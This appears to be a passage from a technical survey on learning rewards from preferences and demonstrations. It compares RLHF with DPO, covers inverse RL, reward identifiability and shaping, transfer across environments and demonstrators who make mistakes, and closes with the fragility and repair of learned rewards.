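The same difference exists in text. A reward model gives a finished summary one score. A policy must choose each word before the rest of the summary exists, so its token probabilities must account for everything that might follow. In the terms used for the car, they encode a value function Q and not just a reward. Getting Q from a reward means solving an RL problem, after which getting a policy from Q takes one line of arithmetic.

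According to this hypothesis, the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward that fits the preferences, and the RL stage computes a policy for it. Together they search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct training searches all policies and so needs more data to find a good one. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, RLHF returns whichever policy in the smaller set makes the preferences most probable. RLHF's advantage should vanish with unlimited data, because direct training would then have enough to determine every choice.

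Judging summaries doesn't seem to need much capacity, which fits this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

The hypothesis also predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is as complex as writing. The researchers tried two ways of arranging this:

- They made the writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. On 6,000 test posts, the reward model improved the directly trained policy by about one percentage point at most.
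- They made the judging harder by using ROUGE-L, a score for how much of a human reference summary reappears in the same order. To judge perfectly, a reward model would need to know the reference summary for every post, and a policy with that knowledge could simply copy it out. Here the reward model gave no improvement. A second pass of direct training raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its ceiling.

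These are good tests because they could have produced the opposite result, but they don't show which mechanism is responsible. A reward model that can't predict the reference summary will be a poor guide whatever the reason, and a two-word summary leaves little room for any method to outperform the others.

The class-size argument can't explain the main result either, because the policy and the reward model have almost the same architecture and number of weights. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume that training a large network favours simple functions when these fit the data. Plenty of research supports that assumption, but they didn't measure how complex their reward models were.

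The models were also small. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge code, an online method's advantage over DPO shrank from 23 points with 1.5 billion parameters to under 7 with 14 billion. This is a reason not to assume that a gap of 10 to 12 points applies to much larger models, although the test isn't directly comparable because the online method learned from verifiable rewards.

### When the reward model is the weak part

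A separate reward model can also lead to a worse policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data when either the reward model or the policy model is too limited. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent an optimal policy, RLHF finds the best available policy and DPO may not. If the policy model can represent an optimal policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO can find the optimal policy, while RLHF may optimise the wrong reward.

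They reproduced both cases with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. RLHF did better when they froze half the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they let the reward model adjust only its last block and output layer.

Shi and colleagues also found a case where a reward takes less data even though both classes have the same number of parameters and contain the right answer. Suppose answers have d features, but the reward depends on only k of them. With n preference pairs, the error of the fitted reward is then of order

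$$\text{reward model: } \; \frac{k\log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \; \frac{d}{n}$$

DPO can't use the fact that few features affect the reward, because its token probabilities mix the reward with the value of what may come next, and that value can depend on all d features.

The saving in data may be modest. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which about 4% to 8% of the features were enough for an effective reward model. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, k log d is about 345, so the reward model needs roughly a third as much data if the constants are equal. Searching for the right 50 features is also slow. A faster method has a guaranteed error of order √(k log d/n), which in this example is better than d/n only up to about 2,900 pairs. The proof covers answers of two tokens, but in Shi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, learning a separate reward also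 took less data than DPO.

### A policy that can judge but not write

A key step in Swamy and colleagues' generation-verification argument is that policies used as reward models are less accurate because they have to learn the harder task of writing. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that such policies don't have to learn to write.

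DPO's reward for an answer depends on how far the policy has raised that answer's probability above its starting value. The reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one without the total probability of correct answers rising by more than a factor of e^{δ/β}, where β is a constant that scales the reward. With δ = β the factor is 2.7. If the starting model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the trained model's reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one while the model still solves the problem fewer than three times in a billion.

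The test used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A billion-parameter policy failed to generate any correct routes, but when used as a reward model it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than a separate reward model at 98.0%.

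Razin and colleagues think the real problem is that policies used as reward models rely too much on particular words. Raising the probability of one answer can lower the probability of another that has the same meaning but different tokens. In one experiment, they trained policies and separate reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the separate reward models stayed perfect, while the policies ranked the right answer higher only about 2% of the time.

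The difference was smaller with ordinary chat data. Separate reward models judged 75% of new pairs correctly, and the policies 65%. For paraphrased or translated answers, the figures were 67% and 60%. But the policies did better on maths and code, with 72% against 62% for the reward models.

Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. Their result removes one piece of evidence for that explanation, the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of reward model. The two-word and ROUGE-L tests still support it, although shorter summaries would also contain fewer tokens that could mislead a policy.

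### From preferences to demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the same argument applies to demonstrations, but a demonstration, unlike a preference pair, doesn't include a worse answer. A reward that gives every answer the same high score fits every demonstration, like the lenient marking scheme in the exam example, but it can't explain why people rejected the worse answer in a preference pair.

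*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes inverse RL for text as supervised fine-tuning with one extra constraint, that the policy must be optimal for some reward. If every policy is optimal for some reward, the constraint changes nothing. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this equivalence for text in *Beyond Imitation*. So a learned reward can improve on fine-tuning only if the designer restricts the reward, adds information, or gets more out of imperfect training.

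The current work began in 2024, when Wulfmeier and colleagues, in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Sun and van der Schaar, in *Inverse-RLignment*, applied inverse RL to demonstrated text. Swamy and colleagues list both among the studies in which interactive training did better than ordinary next-token prediction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents Sun and van der Schaar's approach as an alternative to preference data, which is expensive to collect and often noisy.

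Li and colleagues get a reward from fine-tuning itself, without training a separate model. They save a copy of the model halfway through fine-tuning and reward each token by how much its log-probability rose in the second half:

$$\hat r(s_t, a_t) = \log \pi_{\text{final}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{halfway}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

They then run RL on the same 100,000 prompts for four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge, the new policies beat the fine-tuned ones in 57% to 67% of comparisons. Without the halfway copy, the figure falls to between 45% and 51%, because raw log-probabilities favour short answers.

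This reward can't be simpler than the policy, because it consists of two versions of the policy. The gain seems to come from pushing the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving it. The gain shows that one round of fine-tuning doesn't use everything in the demonstrations, but it doesn't support the idea that rewards are easier to learn.

The same experiments include SPIN, which treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that, on average, a linear version of SPIN makes the same updates as fine-tuning. But in Li and colleagues' tests, SPIN beat the fine-tuned models in 55% to 59% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, so the proof doesn't establish how the two methods compare in practice.

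### Rewards for reasoning

The largest reported gains are on tasks where the model reasons before it answers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a critic to tell good reasoning from bad. The good examples are the demonstrator's solutions and any of the learner's that reach the same final answer. The bad examples are the learner's other solutions and copies of the demonstrator's solutions with errors added.

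On school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 85.8% correctly, compared with 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Across three models and three sets of problems, training with a learned reward gave the higher score in seven of nine cases. But Fanconi and colleagues tried three versions of the reward in each case and counted only the best one. With a reward for every token, the 85.8% fell to 38.4%. Some of the gains were also small. In one case, the best version scored 69.2% against 67.4% for supervised fine-tuning, with a margin of error of more than two points on each. In one of the two cases where the learned reward did worse, it scored 43.3% against 47.2%.

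When a problem has a single numerical answer, comparing final answers is nearly enough to grade a solution. The designers have in effect told the learner which part of a demonstration counts, whereas fine-tuning treats every token as equally important. Such a small, well-chosen reward class should reduce the amount of data needed, although the designers supplied much of it themselves.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) use a critic that sees the demonstrator's answer next to the learner's and has to identify the demonstrator's. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, which can only guess once the learner matches the demonstrator, the critic can also declare a tie. The researchers use RL to train one language model as both learner and critic.

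The method beat baselines that don't use a checker, including supervised fine-tuning, by 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle and 8.2 on advanced maths. Its poems' win rate against the demonstrator's poems was 19.1 points higher than the baselines'. On the puzzle, it nearly matched RL with a perfect checker.

The puzzle has a clear generation-verification gap, since checking that a combination of four numbers makes 24 is much easier than finding one that does. In the advanced maths problems, checking an answer often means solving the problem again, but the method still helped. One likely reason is that the critic can compare an answer with the demonstrator's instead of checking it from scratch. Another is that the demonstrations contain answers without reasoning, so plain fine-tuning teaches the model to answer at once, while RL lets it find useful reasoning for itself. Neither reason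 requires the reward to be easier to learn than the policy.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found no such advantage for long answers. They had a model write out its reasoning, then rewarded it with the log-probability it gave to the demonstrated answer, so there was no separate reward model. On maths problems with short answers, this method did as well as or better than RL with a right-or-wrong grade. On long proofs and general instructions, it only matched supervised fine-tuning.

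In the long-answer tests, the model soon learned to write almost no reasoning, after which its training was nearly the same as fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to preserve the reasoning by rewarding its length or penalising changes from the starting model, but this made the results worse. So RL alone doesn't guarantee better use of demonstrations. The reward was still the likelihood of the demonstrator's exact words, so it penalised a different but equally good proof just as fine-tuning does.

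## What a learned reward can be relied on for

The language-model tests evaluated a learned reward only by the policy it produced. A team may also want to keep the reward itself, to train a different car with it or to find out what the driver was trying to do. Ng and Russell's claim that rewards transfer is about such uses. Fitting the recordings isn't enough to make a reward suitable for these uses, because many rewards fit the recordings equally well.

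### Rewards that fit the same laps

Ruling out the reward of zero everywhere, which fits any recording, does little to narrow down the demonstrator's reward. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if some reward makes the demonstrator's policy strictly better than the alternatives, infinitely many do, even if rewards that differ only in scale are counted as one.

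Some of this ambiguity is trivial. If all runs have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the optimal policy unchanged in any environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes this from ambiguity that comes from the particular environment. In its maze example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also get a small reward from a square y on the way. We can learn how much the agent values y only by observing it in a different maze, with x far away and y close by.

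A less obvious change is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng and others described in 1999. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state, Φ assigns each state an arbitrary number called its potential, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the car gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves. Over a complete run, these gains and losses cancel except for the potentials of the start and end states.

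Suppose a car starts at a junction. A left turn leads straight to the finish, where the car stays and earns nothing more. A right turn leads to a side road, and one more move leads from there to the finish. Each move costs the driver one point, so the driver turns left. Giving the side road a potential of −3 and the other two states a potential of 0 produces the shaped reward:

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
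|---|---|---|
| Turning left at the junction | −1 | −1 |
| Turning right at the junction | −1 | −4 |
| Driving from the side road to the finish | −1 | +2 |
| **Old roads:** total after turning left | −1 | −1 |
| **Old roads:** total after turning right | −2 | −2 |
| **New roads:** total after turning left | −2 | +1 |
| **New roads:** total after turning right | −1 | −4 |

On the old roads, each route scores the same under both rewards, so we can't distinguish the rewards however many laps we watch. This also holds if the driver errs at random in the way maximum-entropy inverse RL assumes, because such a driver turns left 73% of the time under either reward.

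Then the council reroutes the traffic, so that the right turn leads straight to the finish and the left turn leads to the side road. Under the true reward, the car should now turn right. The shaped reward sends it left, into the detour, because it penalises the right turn itself. If it had penalised arriving on the side road instead, the penalty would now apply to the left turn and the two rewards would still agree. We can't tell from the recordings which version is correct, because on the old roads every right turn led to the side road.

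Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much remains open. They assume that the demonstrator's policy π is *soft-optimal*, meaning that it maximises the total reward plus a bonus for randomness. If the bonus has weight 1, the rewards that fit π are those of the form

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

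where P gives the probabilities of the next state and v can be any function of the state. On a track with 1,000 points and three steering choices, a reward has 3,000 entries. The driver's policy supplies only 2,000 independent numbers, because the three probabilities at each point add up to 1. The remaining 1,000 numbers are the values of v. They are free because behaviour doesn't show whether a driver likes a place for itself or for where it leads.

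### When the ambiguity is harmless

Setting v to zero in this formula gives the reward log π, so a team that has cloned the driver already has, without inverse RL, a reward that fits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under log π as under any other reward that fits. Shaping adds v(s) to the value of starting in state s, whatever the policy does afterwards, so v(s) cancels from the difference between two policies' values.

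At the junction on the old roads, log π is −0.31 for the left turn and −1.31 for the right turn. On the side road, where only one move is possible, it is 0. The left route therefore scores exactly one point higher, as it does under the true reward. A team comparing several driving programs on the same track can score them with a cloned policy's log-probabilities, and in principle identifying the true reward would not improve the comparison.

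In practice, the clone has to be accurate about actions the driver rarely takes. An action with a probability of one in 10,000 scores 2.3 points more than one with a probability of one in 100,000, and a thousand laps may not contain enough examples to tell them apart. The team still needs runs or known dynamics to find out which states and actions each program produces.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, for finite datasets, a standard form of maximum-entropy inverse RL is equivalent to cloning if the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of the candidate policies. They also bound the error in the weights for rewards that are linear in a few features. The equivalence resembles the one Li and colleagues proved for text.

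### When the ambiguity matters

The exact reward matters when the dynamics or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to read the reward as a description of the driver's aims. Cao and colleagues connect the first case to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people choose their behaviour in response to the rules they face, so a model fitted to their past behaviour can mispredict what they will do under new rules. A city predicting how drivers would respond to a toll has this problem.

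A learned reward can be misinterpreted even when nothing has changed. Someone who read the shaped reward as the driver's aims would wrongly conclude that the driver hates right turns and enjoys leaving side roads.

One remedy, used by Fu and colleagues, is to restrict the learned reward to depend only on the current state. At the junction, this excludes the shaped reward, which scores the two turns differently. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the dynamics meet a certain condition, a state-only reward that fits in one environment produces the right policy in all of them. In their tests, policies retrained with such rewards under changed dynamics were optimal or nearly so, while methods that ignored shaping failed. But the assumption is false for a driver who cares about fuel, because that driver has preferences about actions as well as states.

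Economists more often assume that one action, usually doing nothing, has a reward of zero or some known value in every state. This picks out a single reward function, which is the true one only if the assumed value is right.

### Demonstrations from two environments

A team can also get the missing information from demonstrations in a second environment. After the council reroutes the traffic, a soft-optimal driver turns right 73% of the time, but the shaped reward predicts a left turn more than 99% of the time. A few new laps are therefore enough to reject the shaped reward.

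Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations in two environments generally determine the reward up to a constant, if the environments differ sufficiently and the demonstrator pursues the same reward in both. Two demonstrators with different discount factors can also be enough, because a more impatient demonstrator's choices depend less on what comes later.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for "sufficiently". In an environment with |S| states, the reward can be changed in |S| independent ways without affecting behaviour. One of these, adding a constant, is the same in every environment. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when adding a constant is the only change that leaves behaviour unaffected in both.

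This condition assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how it can fail with finite data. In its example, an agent gets a reward for being in one of two states. Its actions have no effect on the next state in one training environment and almost none in the other, so it acts almost at random in both. The two environments satisfy the exact condition, yet the true reward multiplied by −1 fits the behaviour nearly perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the rewarded state, a policy trained on the negated reward tries to leave it.

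Their remedy is to measure how different the environments are. For each environment, the rewards that fit form a flat surface in the space of all rewards, and the true reward lies where the two surfaces meet. If the surfaces cross at a wide angle, a small error in locating each one moves the crossing point only a little. If they are nearly parallel, it can move a long way. Let ε̂ be the demonstrators' largest shortfall from optimal under the learned reward in the training environments, and θ the relevant angle. The loss in any new environment is then at most

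$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where C depends on the task. The guarantee is about 90 times weaker at 6° than at 60°. They also prove that a reward from a single environment transfers approximately to similar dynamics. That may cover the same car with slightly worn tyres, but a truck would probably be too different.

In a simulated grid with wind, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from two demonstrators, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, then tested it in a south wind and in a grid with no wind but rearranged controls. Stronger winds made the two training environments differ more, and the learned rewards then transferred better, as the theory predicts. However, the constants in the bounds are large, so the guarantee may require far more demonstrations than a real project could collect.

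### Choosing the environments

If two environments can be enough, a learner that chooses its environments well should need few demonstrations. Amin and Singh consider a learner that can set the dynamics any way it likes. It first finds the demonstrator's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs of states. It then values every other state by offering a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. Because one experiment can test many states at once, the learner needs about 21 experiments to value 100 states to an accuracy of 1%. This much control is impossible in driving, where the learner would have to send the driver from any point on a track to any other with a chosen probability.

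Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume only a fixed list of available environments. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known degree of randomness. In a warm-up phase, the learner requests demonstrations in each environment in turn. After that, it repeats three steps:

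1. Estimate the reward from all the demonstrations so far.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the best policy there depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.
3. Request the next demonstration in the environment where this dependence is greatest.

Once the warm-up is long enough, the worst loss across the listed environments falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, and the length of the list doesn't affect this rate. In an environment outside the list, a further loss can remain, however many demonstrations there are, if behaviour there depends on a part of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals.

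The researchers tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each learner 100 demonstrated runs, either from a list of ten environments or from just one of them, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. In one type of list, all the environments differed from each other by similar amounts, while in the other, some were close to each other and some were isolated.

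| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inverse RL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

The losses are in hundredths of a reward point. With evenly different lists, most of the benefit came from variety, and taking turns was nearly as good as choosing. Choosing mattered more with uneven lists and in a separate test with 100 mazes. In the maze test, the active learner without a warm-up needed 20 runs to do as well as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes with no solution, where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same.

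The version without a warm-up did best, although the guarantee requires one, so the theory seems stricter than necessary here. All the environments were small, and the demonstrators were programs that followed the assumed model exactly.

Unlike the other methods in the opening comparison, this one requires the ability to change the environment. The demonstrator also has to perform the task again under the new conditions, so a simulator alone isn't enough. A robotics lab can do this easily by changing the weight or friction of the objects its operator handles, and a driving simulator can make the road wet. Old logs contain such variety only by luck, for example if the same driver raced on several tracks. Combining logs from different drivers is risky, because the proofs assume that the drivers all want the same thing.

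### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Cloning copies the demonstrator's habitual errors, though it can remove rare slips if the policy always takes its most probable action. Inverse RL can do better than the demonstrator if it correctly treats the errors as poor execution rather than as part of what the demonstrator was aiming for.

Most methods assume that the more reward a mistake would lose, the less likely a demonstrator is to make it. Suppose a driver chooses between two exits, one worth a point less reward than the other, and takes the worse one 40% of the time. Inverse RL infers that the better exit has the higher reward, and a policy that maximises this reward always takes it. A clone that reproduces the driver's choices gets 0.4 points less than that policy on average.

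But suppose the driver takes the worse exit 60% of the time, out of habit. Inverse RL then infers that this exit is worth 0.4 points more than the other, and the optimised policy takes it every time. That policy loses one point, while the clone loses 0.6 on average.

A learner might try to infer the driver's errors and aims together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and for any reward, some planner produces that policy. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy it adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour makes that policy's loss at least half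 the maximum possible.

The usual response to such a result is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be nearly as short as a description of the behaviour itself:

- The driver wants nothing and just happens to follow this policy.
- The driver wants to take exactly these actions and looks no further ahead than the next one.
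- The driver wants to avoid exactly these actions and always picks whatever is worst.

A sensible explanation must also include details such as how badly the driver misjudges braking distances and in which conditions, so it is probably longer. The researchers argue for this last step informally and state it as a conjecture.

Any explanation of a demonstrator's behaviour provably has a mirror image of about the same length. For example, a driver who wants short laps and is fairly good at getting them behaves identically to one who wants long laps and is equally bad at getting them. Observing the driver in more environments doesn't help, because the two explanations make the same prediction in all of them. The results about two environments avoided this problem by assuming a soft-optimal demonstrator.

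A good fit doesn't confirm that assumption either. The formula with log π shows that any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. Assumptions about how demonstrators discount the future are also hard to confirm from a good fit. In a small test in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), two demonstrators shared a reward but had different discount factors. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, exactly one reward fitted, up to a constant, and about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that two rewards can produce the same behaviour in a demonstrator with non-exponential discounting but have different optimal policies under exponential discounting. In that case, the ambiguity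 does harm even if the dynamics never change.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. A designer can build in some of these *normative assumptions*, as Syed and Schapire did by declaring which driving features were good. The assumptions don't have to be perfect. Villin and colleagues show that their bound on the loss grows only in proportion to how far the demonstrator departs from the assumed model. But the designer has to judge the size of that departure from other knowledge of the demonstrator.

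### Optimising a reward that is slightly wrong

In Villin and colleagues' tests, inverse RL and cloning both learned from recordings made in a single environment. Inverse RL did worse than cloning in new environments, by 18.2 to 15.1 and by 24.4 to 20.0, even though it could retrain for each one while the clone kept the same policy. Being able to retrain is supposed to be inverse RL's great advantage.

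Retraining can make things worse, as the junction example shows. On the new roads, every left turn unnecessarily loses a point. A clone turns left 73% of the time, so it loses 0.73 points on average. A soft-optimal policy retrained on the shaped reward turns left more than 99% of the time and loses 0.99. The clone does no more damage than the driver's old behaviour would, whereas retraining favours whatever the reward scores highly, including the parts of the reward that the recordings never determined. In the tests, the gap was modest and appeared only in the worst of the new environments. When the training environments were equivalent to one another, all the methods did about equally well across them.

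More ordinary errors have the same effect. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models on the true reward, but only for transitions from a skilled policy's runs. In a simple grid world, policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. Tests with artificial transitions showed that the reward model relied on a coincidence in the training environment. The paper could then describe a changed environment in which a policy that maximised the learned reward would get no true reward.

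A learned reward can fail even in its original environment. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards that a learner infers from preferences while it trains a policy. Some of these rewards worked for that policy but couldn't train a new one from scratch. A likely reason is that such a reward only has to correct the current policy's faults, and a new policy starts with different ones.

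For a team that only wants a policy for the original environment, the best way to handle errors in the learned reward is to keep the inverse RL loop running. When the policy starts visiting a state that the reward scores too highly, its runs stop resembling the demonstrations, and the next reward update lowers that score. The guarantees for feature matching cover the policies this loop produces, but not a policy trained later on the final reward alone.

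A team that wants to reuse a learned reward should test it by training new policies from scratch, which McKinney and colleagues recommend as a standard check. The results on transfer suggest doing this under changed dynamics too. If the reward fails, feedback on the resulting policies can help to repair it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on repaired rewards for controlling traffic, managing a pandemic and monitoring blood glucose, and the policies were nearly optimal in all three tasks. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training continued for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper therefore recommends training a new policy for about as long as the policies used during the repair were trained.
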